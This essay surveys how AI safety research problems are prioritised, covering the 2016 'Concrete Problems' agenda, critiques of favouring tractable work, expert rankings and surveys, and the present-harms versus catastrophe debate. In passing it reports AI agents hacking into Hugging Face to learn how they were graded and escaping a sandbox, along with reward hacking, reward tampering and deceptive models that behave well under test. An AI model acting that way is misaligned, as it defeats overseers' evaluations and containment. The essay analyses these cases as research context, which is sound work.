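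Researchers soon built the kind of toy test the paper had asked for. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) put agents in small grid-like environments, one of which tested for side effects. Standard agents earned plenty of the reward they could see but, as expected, failed the tests where that reward left out part of what the designer wanted, because they had no mechanism for handling the difference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes some progress from inverse reward design, in which an agent treats its stated reward as an incomplete description of what people want. Yet in the same year Hendrycks and colleagues gave "unintended consequences", which includes side effects, a tractability score of only 1. The toy version was ready for experiments in 2016, but the general problem also requires knowing what people value in a complicated environment, and solving a grid puzzle provides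 little of that knowledge.

**Reward hacking** has become more important. Amodei and colleagues expected it to become more common as agents and their environments got more complex, because complicated systems have more loopholes. They also described agents that interfere with whatever calculates their reward. OpenAI's agents did something close to this in 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. The experiments Amodei and colleagues proposed in 2016 used artificial worlds in which an agent could distort its own senses. Researchers can now study the problem in commercial models, so it is more ready for research than it was, though nobody has solved it.

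**Scalable oversight** had the greatest commercial success. One proposed method was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions where a person had not given a judgment. RLHF does essentially this with people's comparisons of answers. Amodei and colleagues anticipated the dispute over its effect on capabilities, writing that progress here would probably be useful for reinforcement learning whether or not it helped safety. RLHF reduces the number of judgments people need to make, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to judge work they can't understand, so that part of the problem remains open.

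**Safe exploration** was arguably the most studied of the five in 2016. It became less urgent for language models, since a model predicting the next word of an existing text cannot break anything. It matters again now that developers train and test agents that use computers. The quickest protection is to let an agent experiment only in a simulation or another environment where mistakes are reversible, but OpenAI's agents got out of one.

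**Distributional shift** split into several research areas. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well in unfamiliar conditions and to detect when it was performing badly. The 2021 list covers these aims under robustness, anomaly detection and calibration. Training on far more varied data has helped, but Hendrycks and colleagues noted that even enormous amounts of driving data had not prepared self-driving cars for rare situations. Arb Research's review still lists goals that fail to carry over to new conditions as a problem researchers are trying to solve.

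So a problem's readiness in 2016 was a poor predictor of how far research on it would get, and commercial demand was probably a better one. Companies needed a way to train chatbots from limited human judgment and paid for research on it, whereas few customers were asking for robots that avoided side effects such as knocking over a vase.

### Did the list describe real accidents?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures. Its example for safe exploration was companies testing self-driving technology on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US investigators named Uber's poor safety culture as the cause, and found that its managers could already check on their drivers afterwards but rarely did. A researcher might instead conclude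 that the system needed a better way to cope with an inattentive driver.

Their example of the scalable oversight problem was a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained it on medical guidelines and journals instead. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The project closed before any doctor trusted the tool with real patients. The example arguably fits distributional shift at least as well, since the training data no longer matched medical practice.

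Raji and Dobbe illustrate side effects with Netflix, which released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and then faced a privacy lawsuit. They argue that a company may knowingly accept such harm to others, so it is a mistake to assume every harm is an oversight by a well-meaning designer.

The hand-picked examples from three areas show that a precisely stated failure can be the wrong one, but they cannot establish how often technical problems cause accidents. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to check their problem descriptions against real incidents. This seems a sensible addition to the conditions for readiness where incidents exist, but it cannot be a requirement for failures that nobody has seen yet.

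### Do researchers avoid the problems that matter most?

A preference for ready problems can lead a whole field to study what is easy to measure. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

His explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. One newcomer works on getting a model to reveal what it knows even when the evidence has been tampered with. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for another field. Another newcomer works on debate between models, gets some modest results and keeps his funding. If 50 people start on each kind of problem, and 90% of the first group leave within a year but only 20% of the second, then 40 of the remaining 45 researchers are working on the easier problems, whether or not those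 problems matter.

Wentworth adds that companies will favour safety theories that let them keep racing, and that researchers who glimpse a hard problem tend to switch to an easier one and justify it afterwards. Nate Soares makes a related complaint in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will start to carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does, and thinks current research neglects this problem.

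The available counts are consistent with the criticism but can't confirm it. Alignment training and interpretability account for almost half of the safety papers at leading conferences, and many of the projects in Arb Research's review aim to make models behave well in the average case rather than the worst case. But Arb Research admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can already write papers about. Anyone who counts published research will mostly find this kind of work, however much other work is going on.

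One reviewer of Wentworth's essay replied that much of what he criticises is "correct prioritization by tractability". The three-factor formula partly supports this reply, because another researcher adds nothing by working on a problem where nobody can make progress, however important it is. But people judge tractability by visible results, so a hard problem may look intractable because few people with the right training have tried it for long enough. This is why Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist.

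### Failures that trial and error will miss

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In an earlier essay, *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argued that research on AI catastrophe should concentrate on cases where this process breaks down:

1. People can usually fix a problem that they can see and have time to correct.
2. So if AI does cause a catastrophe, it will probably be because something stopped people from seeing the problem or from correcting it in time.
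3. Research on failures that people can find by trial and error will therefore do little to prevent a catastrophe.

A sudden jump in ability could leave no time for corrections, and a deceptive model could behave well whenever people test it. But Wentworth thinks trial and error can also fail in more ordinary ways. Suppose a software manager pays programmers to reduce error messages. They can earn the money by making the program fail silently, and then nobody knows what to fix. He believes RLHF has the same fault, because it rewards a model for whatever looks good to people and so favours mistakes they overlook.

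People may also not know what to test for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on the population took decades of widespread use to appear, so no short laboratory test would have revealed them. Some goals also have no good measure. In an example from Paul Christiano that Wentworth quotes, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different arguments and see which ones work, but someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her has no comparable result to check.

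These examples are good evidence that trial and error is not enough. The third step of the argument is weaker, because seeing a problem doesn't fix it. The attack on Hugging Face happened even though Kapoor and Narayanan thought known control methods would have prevented it. Somebody has to make a known method cheap and reliable enough for companies to use.

The argument also leaves out tractability. Suppose that trial and error has an even chance of being enough. If it is, a research programme on visible failures would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. If it isn't, a programme on hidden failures would cut the risk from 90% to 89%. Averaged over both possibilities, the work on visible failures reduces the risk by one percentage point and the work on hidden failures by half a point, even though most of the danger comes from hidden failures. Different numbers could reverse the answer,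 so the dispute is largely about how much progress people can make on failures they cannot yet observe.

Conceptual work can make such progress by showing that a plan would fail before anyone builds it, as Amodei and colleagues did with the penalty for changing a room. They also considered penalising an agent for how much influence it has, using a standard measure from information theory. They noticed that a button for cutting off electricity to a million homes would count as only one bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or not. An experiment in a toy world without such a button might never have exposed the flaw. Conceptual work can also turn a vague worry into a specific description of a failure, which experimenters need before they can begin.

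*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind current models, came from experiments and often from crude tricks, and that alignment will probably progress the same way. That history is relevant, but those experimenters had a convenient score to measure progress, such as how well a model predicted the next word. Trial and error is much less useful when the score may be wrong.

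### Small-scale versions and a portfolio

The most practical reply to the streetlight criticism is to make hard-to-study problems measurable. If a future failure is too dangerous or too well hidden to study directly, researchers can sometimes create a small version of it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021 that researchers plant hidden functions in models to check whether detection methods could find them. Anthropic later ran an experiment of this kind, using a model with a hidden objective. It gave researchers a defined failure, a test and a score to beat for a problem that had seemed impossible to measure.

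Small versions can mislead, though. Researchers who plant a hidden goal know that it exists and what kind of goal it is, while a goal that arises by accident may look quite different inside the model. A more capable model may also be better at hiding its goal. Success on a small version is therefore good evidence that a method can work, but only weak evidence that it will work when it matters. Failure is more informative, since a method that misses a planted goal in a weak model is unlikely to find a better-hidden one in a strong model.

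Researchers could also move towards the real problem in small steps. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, considers an AI that is fairly powerful, more or less under control, and mostly willing to let people correct it in familiar situations. It examines whether careful trial and error could make such a system fully open to correction. The essay is fairly sympathetic to this approach, but it still describes trying to build a superintelligence that way as reckless and likely to fail.

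Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* attributes much of the disagreement among experts to this uncertainty. Supporting several approaches is a sensible response. 80,000 Hours recommends that a large group spread its people over several problems, with each person considering where they have an advantage over the others.

A simple model suggests how to divide researchers between approaches. Suppose there is a 70% chance that experiments on current models are the approach that will matter, and a 30% chance that conceptual work is. If each doubling of the people on the right approach adds the same value, the best division of 100 researchers is 70 on experiments and 30 on conceptual work. Putting everyone on experiments would be a mistake, because the first few people on conceptual work add so much. If a doubling of conceptual work achieves only a third as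 much as a doubling of experimental work, the best number of conceptual researchers falls to about 12.

A portfolio does not address Wentworth's criticism if funders judge all of it by the same measure. If they renew grants according to papers and benchmark scores, the conceptual researchers will gradually leave or switch to easier problems, as in his example. Funders could instead ask whether researchers have ruled out a plausible plan, described a failure more precisely or given experimenters something new to test. These results are harder to count than papers, and a funder would need advisers who understand the work well enough to recognise an advance.

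## How do experts and institutions rank safety problems, and do they agree?

Funders who cannot judge safety problems often ask experts to rank them. Since 2023 several groups have collected experts' views through interviews, surveys, workshops and conferences. The experts broadly agree on the need for better ways to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and to monitor AI agents. The resulting lists differ on much else, largely because the experts were answering different questions.

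### Scoring research areas

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Each person rated only areas they knew, from one to five, by how far they agreed with two statements:

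- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages, so the highest possible score was 25. They did not score neglectedness, the third factor in the usual framework. These areas came top:

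| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 to 4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
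| Testing hacking abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding abilities that earlier tests missed | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

According to O'Brien and colleagues, six of the ten highest-ranked areas are about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Harm from interactions between AI systems also ranked high, and most of the lowest-ranked areas were mathematical theories of how machine learning works.

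The exact order means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a five. If one of them had given it a four, the area would have dropped to third place. The sixth area is a safer choice for a funder because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

An average can also hide disagreement. Designing AI systems that can be proved safe, the kind of work that Britain's Safeguarded AI programme funds, ranked 45th with a middling score. Its 12 raters disagreed more than those of any other area, with some rating it very highly and others very low. A funder looking for ambitious bets might reasonably prefer an area like this to one that everybody finds fairly promising.

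The ranking leaves out another 29 areas because too few people rated them, so their absence is not evidence that experts consider them unimportant. They include every area under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. By autumn 2026, that ability was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting to slow development.

All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area high on both importance and tractability. This is a fairly weak signal for funders, although O'Brien and colleagues consider it a strong one. Respondents were rating fields they had chosen to work in, and because the survey was anonymous, it is impossible to check how far they favoured their own.

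### The most important projects were rarely the most cost-effective

A workshop on AI security shows how much a ranking depends on the question. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, began with interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which 14 experts from industry, government and civil society then expanded and rated for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers searched for existing projects with the same aim. The results went into a formula:

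Cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If nine groups are already working on something, the formula assigns a tenth group one-tenth of the value.

In the workshop's ranking by importance, a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, sharing information about threats and incidents came second, and rules for what AI agents may do came third. In its ranking by cost-effectiveness, an online collection of security guidance came first, followed by specifications for expert red-teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) and plans for responding to incidents. Only information sharing and a framework for managing the risks of agents appear in both published top tens.

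Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model even while it is running, scored 42.7 for importance, almost five times as much as the collection of guidance. But the collection was roughly 100 times as cost-effective, because it would take much less effort and had less competition. That makes it a sensible first purchase for someone with a small budget, but not a good use of a large one, since it only needs to be built once.

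The importance scores are less precise than they look. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of one to five into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had seen, so a five counts ten times as much as a four. If all 14 experts rate a project, changing one rating from four to five raises its average by 6.4 points. Two such changes would move the ninth-ranked project into first place.

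Counting existing projects is also flawed, because it gives a large programme the same weight as a modest one and misses work that companies keep secret. An area may therefore look more neglected than it is.

Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and security audits. Red-teaming specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Protocols for auditing AI companies had the second-highest raw score, but the published list omits them because they were already on the importance list. The authors disclose this conflict of interest, and reviewers with no financial stake checked whether the method favoured the company. The scores came from the outside experts, not the authors. But Irregular's staff helped design the method, and the organisers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, so a funder would benefit from a second opinion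 on those two items.

### Ranking risks is not ranking research

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a much larger group of experts ranked the dangers themselves. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give ratings and reasons anonymously, see everyone else's, and can then change their ratings. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or confident person to sway the group. Seeing other people's reasons helps clear up disagreements that come only from reading a question differently.

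The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about from a list of 24, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

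| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The average severities are almost tied, but the chances of catastrophe differ more. False information scored nearly as high as dangerous capabilities on average severity because experts expected it to cause much moderate harm. The third column is therefore more useful than the second to someone concerned mainly with tail risks. A large enough financial loss also counts as a catastrophe, so the percentages are not chances of mass death alone. They may also be too high, since Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes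 higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

This Delphi study's severity ranking is an average, and the experts still differed sharply over how likely catastrophe was. The study tested for consensus only on other questions, such as who is most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was or which precautions would work, so a funder can't use the ranking alone to choose which research to support. For example, competition between developers ranks among the most severe risks, but a treaty or law might reduce it more than any experiment could. A single research advance, such as a better way to monitor models, might also reduce several of the 24 risks.

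The last column is weak evidence about tractability. The experts estimated that precautions would cut the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, and from dangerous capabilities by a little under half. But they had to imagine the precautions for themselves, and they considered everything that companies and governments might do, not just research.

### A list that everyone can sign

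*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes research that scientists from rival companies and countries can agree is worth doing, but does not score it. An eight-person committee, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and researchers from China, wrote the first draft from existing reports and research agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference in April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments.

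That version divided technical research into three areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify, build and check a safe system. Control covers monitoring a system after it is built and intervening when necessary. The control area included a short part on societal resilience.

A larger committee revised the document after a second conference in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and added societal resilience as a fourth area. The committee concluded that preventing harm was clearly not enough because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown, citing cyberattacks and sexual deepfakes in particular. Models whose weights anyone can download made the problem worse, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall a copy. The new area includes faster repair of vulnerable software, shared reporting of incidents,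 and ways to identify AI agents online.

A document like this is good evidence that people who might be expected to disagree find an idea acceptable, but poor evidence of how much they care about it. Nobody voted on the items, so a reader cannot tell whether one had 95 enthusiastic supporters or 55 supporters and 45 people who didn't object. The drafting process also favours broad terms such as "evaluations", which people can agree on even if they would disagree about which evaluation to fund first. The 2026 text reports a high level of agreement on priorities but also notes that contributors differ on how to prioritise the research objectives, which is the question a funder most needs answered.

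Both versions exclude policy research, but the 2026 contributors wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. Someone who reads only the list of research topics could wrongly conclude that the whole problem is a lack of research.

### Why the lists differ

The next table compares the lists on five subjects. The 2026 revision of the Singapore document has no ranks, so its column gives the area each subject belongs to.

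| Subject | O'Brien and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues | Saeri and colleagues | Singapore, 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Six of the top ten | Red-teaming specifications, 2nd for cost-effectiveness | Joint 1st as a risk | Risk assessment |
| Oversight of agents | 4th | Permission rules, 3rd for importance | No matching risk in the top five | Control |
| Mathematical proof of safety | 54th | 9th for importance | Not rated | Development |
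| Responding to incidents | 33rd | 3rd for cost-effectiveness | Not rated | Societal resilience |
| Concentration of power | Too few ratings | In neither top ten | 4th as a risk | Left mainly to policy |

Some of the disagreement between the security workshop and the survey disappears when they are compared on the same question. Mathematical proof seems much more popular in the workshop, but its high ranking there is for importance alone. Its cost-effectiveness score was only 0.03, against 2.29 for the collection of guidance. Confidential computing follows the same pattern. Survey respondents gave it 4.57 out of five for importance but only 3.43 for tractability, and it came 23rd. Both groups therefore thought it important and difficult. The survey's limit of $10 million and two years also counts against engineering projects that need more.

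Who is asked probably matters too. Of the survey respondents who gave their field, 84% worked in machine learning or computing and 7% in policy. The security workshop included four people from government, and its participants ranked a government strategy first. The Delphi study included policy advisers and ethics specialists as well as technical researchers, and its participants ranked concentration of power fourth. In the survey, research on preventing that concentration received too few ratings to be ranked. But the studies also used different questions, so nobody can say how much of the difference in rankings comes from the people and how much from the questions. A better test would put the same questions to several kinds of expert.

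New evidence also changes experts' priorities, although the lists give only a rough idea of how much. *The Singapore Consensus* is the only one of these exercises with a second edition, which gives resilience more weight and cites incidents as the reason. The survey closed in March 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its respondents might well rate incident response higher now.

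*Big Picture AI Safety*, which reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, suggests that some preferences are more stable. The experts were most excited about policy research, testing models from the outside, and interpretability. Testing was just as popular in the 2025 survey, but the results for interpretability were mixed. Checking whether its methods work ranked 13th, while analysing a model's internal features and circuits ranked 60th, with the second-widest disagreement of any area. The interviews and the survey involved different people, so the lower rank may not mean that anyone lost confidence in this work. The interviewer also found more disagreement about basic questions than an outsider might expect, including whether a takeover by misaligned AI is the main danger.

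Four lists favour better evaluations, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had made them. Stephen Casper helped write both Singapore documents and co-wrote the Delphi study. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, co-wrote the security agenda, contributed to the first Singapore document and commented on the survey. The survey and the first Singapore document also drew on some of the same earlier reviews.

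### Which problems can rival countries work on together?

Even a problem that ranks first on every list may be a bad subject for joint research between rivals such as the United States and China. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers four risks of such cooperation: it might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

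Verification, which means checking a specific claim such as how much compute a company used to train a model, does fairly well by these standards. A method for checking that claim is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements. The Open Skies Treaty later let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other would see.

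Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security, and a country that helps design a checking system might include a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Amodei's proposal for agreements with authoritarian governments depends on being able to verify that they comply, which is another reason to start this research early.

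Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are also relatively safe because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The danger is political, because countries and companies have often used international standards to help their own industries.

Infrastructure is harder for countries to share, because computers provided for safety experiments can also be used to train dangerous models, though a general software package for running tests carries much less risk. Evaluations can be harder still, because a useful test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain information that no government wants a rival to have. Tests of this kind came second in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, so each country may have to do some of the highest-ranked research by itself and share the general method or the result instead of the test.

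Bucknall and colleagues assessed the risks of cooperating in each area, but not the benefits. They identify where rivals could most easily begin, and say explicitly that countries need not avoid the harder areas. Researchers already cooperate more than governments do. Since 2017, Americans writing AI safety papers have worked with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other foreign country.

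### Have rankings changed what gets funded?

The grants that O'Brien and colleagues mention match their survey results quite well. Open Philanthropy had given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks, and its call for safety research covered 21 areas, including experiments on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. The survey's ranking cannot have prompted the grants or the call, because the foundation made the grants in 2024 and opened the call in February 2025, and the survey came out in May 2025. More likely, the funder and the experts had similar views, perhaps because they read the same research and talked to the same people. Some experts may also have thought an area tractable because it already had money.

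Safeguarded AI, by contrast, supports the area on which the survey's experts disagreed most. The programme also began before the survey, so it shows only that a large funder can reach a different conclusion from the average expert.

Conference papers are not much more informative. Three areas of research on interactions between AI systems ranked in the survey's top 11, but such work makes up only about 2% of the safety papers that leading conferences have accepted since 2019. That share covers the whole period, so it could hide a recent rise. Even a rise would not prove much, because companies now run large teams of agents and have their own reasons to study them.

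There is better evidence that these exercises influence one another. The Singapore document adopted the idea that rivals have "areas of mutual interest" in safety research and cited Bucknall and colleagues for it. Bengio worked on both, so the idea could easily pass from one to the other.

A fairer test would compare areas that experts rated almost equally but that got different amounts of publicity. The survey contains one such pair. Methods for controlling untrusted models came 15th and research on communication between AI agents came 16th, both with a score of 17.00, but the list of most promising areas stopped at 15. If areas just above such a cut-off later gained more grants and papers than those just below it, the ranking would probably be part of the reason. One pair is far too few to show this, especially as OpenAI's breach gave companies a separate reason to invest in control. Funders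 could provide stronger evidence by recording which projects they planned to support before seeing a ranking and which they supported afterwards.

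## Should research address present harms or future catastrophes?

Expert rankings don't settle whether research should address present harms or future catastrophes, because the answer depends partly on values. Suppose a funder has to choose between making a hospital's prediction tools more reliable and finding out how to keep future AI agents under control, and can afford only one. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called people who want to focus on existing AI "presentists" and those who want to focus on far more advanced AI "futurists". The two groups were arguing well before ChatGPT appeared.

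### The case for present harms

Companies and governments already use AI to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Mistakes by these systems hurt people, many of them already badly off, and better systems would help them right away. Someone can put these people first without denying that AI might cause a catastrophe later. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) observe in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that such a person may believe that people alive today, or the worst-off, have a special moral claim. Critics say that concentrating on distant risks instead makes fairness wait until researchers have dealt with speculative dangers, a delay that *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls "deferred justice".

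A version of this objection comes from poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions why anyone should rank them first. It points out that Kenya had misinformation wars before language models arrived.

The other part of the case is that companies can benefit from warning about catastrophe. A company that says its technology could destroy the world also tells investors that the technology is powerful. The warning makes the company look responsible, and it may lead politicians to regulate hypothetical systems instead of the ones the company sells. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several arguments of this kind. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks technology companies use talk of existential risk to deflect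 attention from harms they cause now. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru distrusts the warnings because some of the people giving them have invested heavily in AI companies.

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts the position more mildly. The campaign group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need governing.

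### The case for preventing catastrophes

People who prioritize future catastrophes usually start with the size of the harm. A faulty benefits system might hurt thousands of people, while a pandemic started with AI's help might kill millions. They also argue that extinction can't be remedied, whereas a government can compensate people whose benefits it wrongly stopped. Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence.

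On this view, distance in time is not a reason to care less, because a death in 2040 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today. Uncertainty is not a good enough reason either, since people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that the situation is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, since people are already putting huge resources into making AI more capable.

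An AI company's warning can be true even if the company profits from it. Such warnings are also an odd way to avoid regulation. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening politicians about AI could easily lead to more rules now.

### An invented example with two projects

A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a faulty hospital tool will cause 1,000 deaths over the next ten years, and that a research project would prevent a fifth of them. It would save 200 lives. For the same money, another project would make an AI catastrophe slightly less likely. On average it would prevent

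*p* × *N* × *r*

deaths, where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *N* is the number of people it would kill, and *r* is the share of the risk that the research would remove.

| Assumptions | *p* | *N* | *r* | Average deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1% | 10 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| Less likely catastrophe | 0.1% | 10 million | 1% | 100 |
| Less effective research | 1% | 10 million | 0.1% | 100 |
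| Human extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 1% | 800,000 |
| Extinction, but unlikely and hard to prevent | 0.01% | 8 billion | 0.01% | 80 |

With the starting figures, the catastrophe project does five times as much good as the hospital project. If either the risk or the effect of the research is ten times smaller, it does half as much good as the hospital project. The last row shows that even the possibility of extinction doesn't settle the matter unless the calculation includes future generations. If extinction would prevent a thousand future lives for every person it killed, and those lives count equally, the 80 becomes about 80,000.

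People argue most about *p*, but *r* may be harder to estimate. The hospital can count deaths before and after the repair, but nobody can observe whether a project removed 1% or 0.01% of the risk of extinction.

The projects also differ in reliability, which the averages don't reflect. With the starting figures, the catastrophe project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the disaster and otherwise saves nobody. A funder who dislikes long odds could reasonably prefer the hospital project, although this reason is weaker for a large funder that supports many projects.

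Someone who thinks that people in danger now have a stronger moral claim might give each of their lives more weight. A weight above five would reverse the result with the starting figures, but reversing the result for extinction at 1% would take a weight above 4,000. Counting only deaths also understates present harms, because it leaves out wrongful arrests, lost jobs and invasions of privacy. Including them means deciding how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death, which people will also disagree about.

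### What do "near-term" and "long-term" mean?

People often call research on present harms "near-term" and research on catastrophes "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that these labels mix up four separate differences:

- **Capabilities:** whether the research is about existing AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it considers effects on society now or far into the future.
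- **Certainty:** whether people understand those effects fairly well or can only speculate about them.
- **Extremity:** whether it covers harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

Each of these is a matter of degree. They are related, since someone looking for extreme harms often has to accept more speculation, but they can vary independently. One guide that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote defined near-term issues by when society faces them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. These definitions leave no clear place for, say, the effect of today's data collection on attitudes to privacy in 50 years.

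Two projects show the difference between research on present harms and research on future catastrophes. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A company might use it when someone asks to have their personal records removed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) includes it among influential safety work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For example, widespread false information could stop governments from responding properly to a pandemic.

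| Scale | Machine unlearning | Present AI as a risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing models | Existing and near-term systems |
| Impacts | Mostly immediate | Possibly decades away |
| Certainty | Fairly high, since the model has demonstrably used the data | Low, since the harm needs several steps |
| Extremity | Usually one person or group at a time | Up to human extinction |

The second project is near-term on the first scale and long-term on the other three. Machine unlearning can also change position while the method stays the same. If a developer used it to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons, it would move to the extreme end of the last scale.

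Prunkl and Whittlestone think the simple labels "near-term" and "long-term" have led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and took it as evidence against Nick Bostrom's warnings, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive. Their actual disagreement was about how important and tractable it was to work on the danger at that point.

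The labels may also have hidden some neglected research. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed research groups on the first two scales, with the AI Now Institute at the near end of both. They put the Centre for the Governance of AI at the far end for impacts, but across the whole range for capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone themselves mostly studied the medium- and long-term effects of fairly near-term AI, which they chose because few others studied it.

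The four scales make disagreements clearer but don't resolve them, because two people can agree on where a project belongs on every scale and still disagree about whether to fund it. Evidence can narrow the factual disagreements, such as how fast AI will improve, but no experiment will settle how much the worst-off matter compared with the greatest number.

### How far the two kinds of research overlap

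Many who have written about the dispute think it is unnecessary. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division a mistake. They argue that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could significantly affect what happens later. For instance, a rule that makes companies report accidents with today's chatbots may still be in force when much stronger systems arrive. They also argue that people working on immediate problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency plans.

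Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar case for technical research. Their table of 12 problems marks each one as directly reducing future risks and at least one kind of present risk. Nine reduce the risk that an individual ML system will fail, eight help organisations operate such systems safely, and five reduce risks to institutions or society. ML for cybersecurity is marked for every kind of risk, since the same tool could protect a company's customer records today and the weights of a dangerous model later.

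The table is good evidence that a researcher can often work on both, but it shows little about how much the work helps with each. A tick could mean a large benefit or a tiny one, and Hendrycks and colleagues assigned the ticks by judgment. Their list also excludes fairness and privacy, so the table mostly compares present and future accidents, attacks and misuse, and leaves out many of the harms that presentists care about most.

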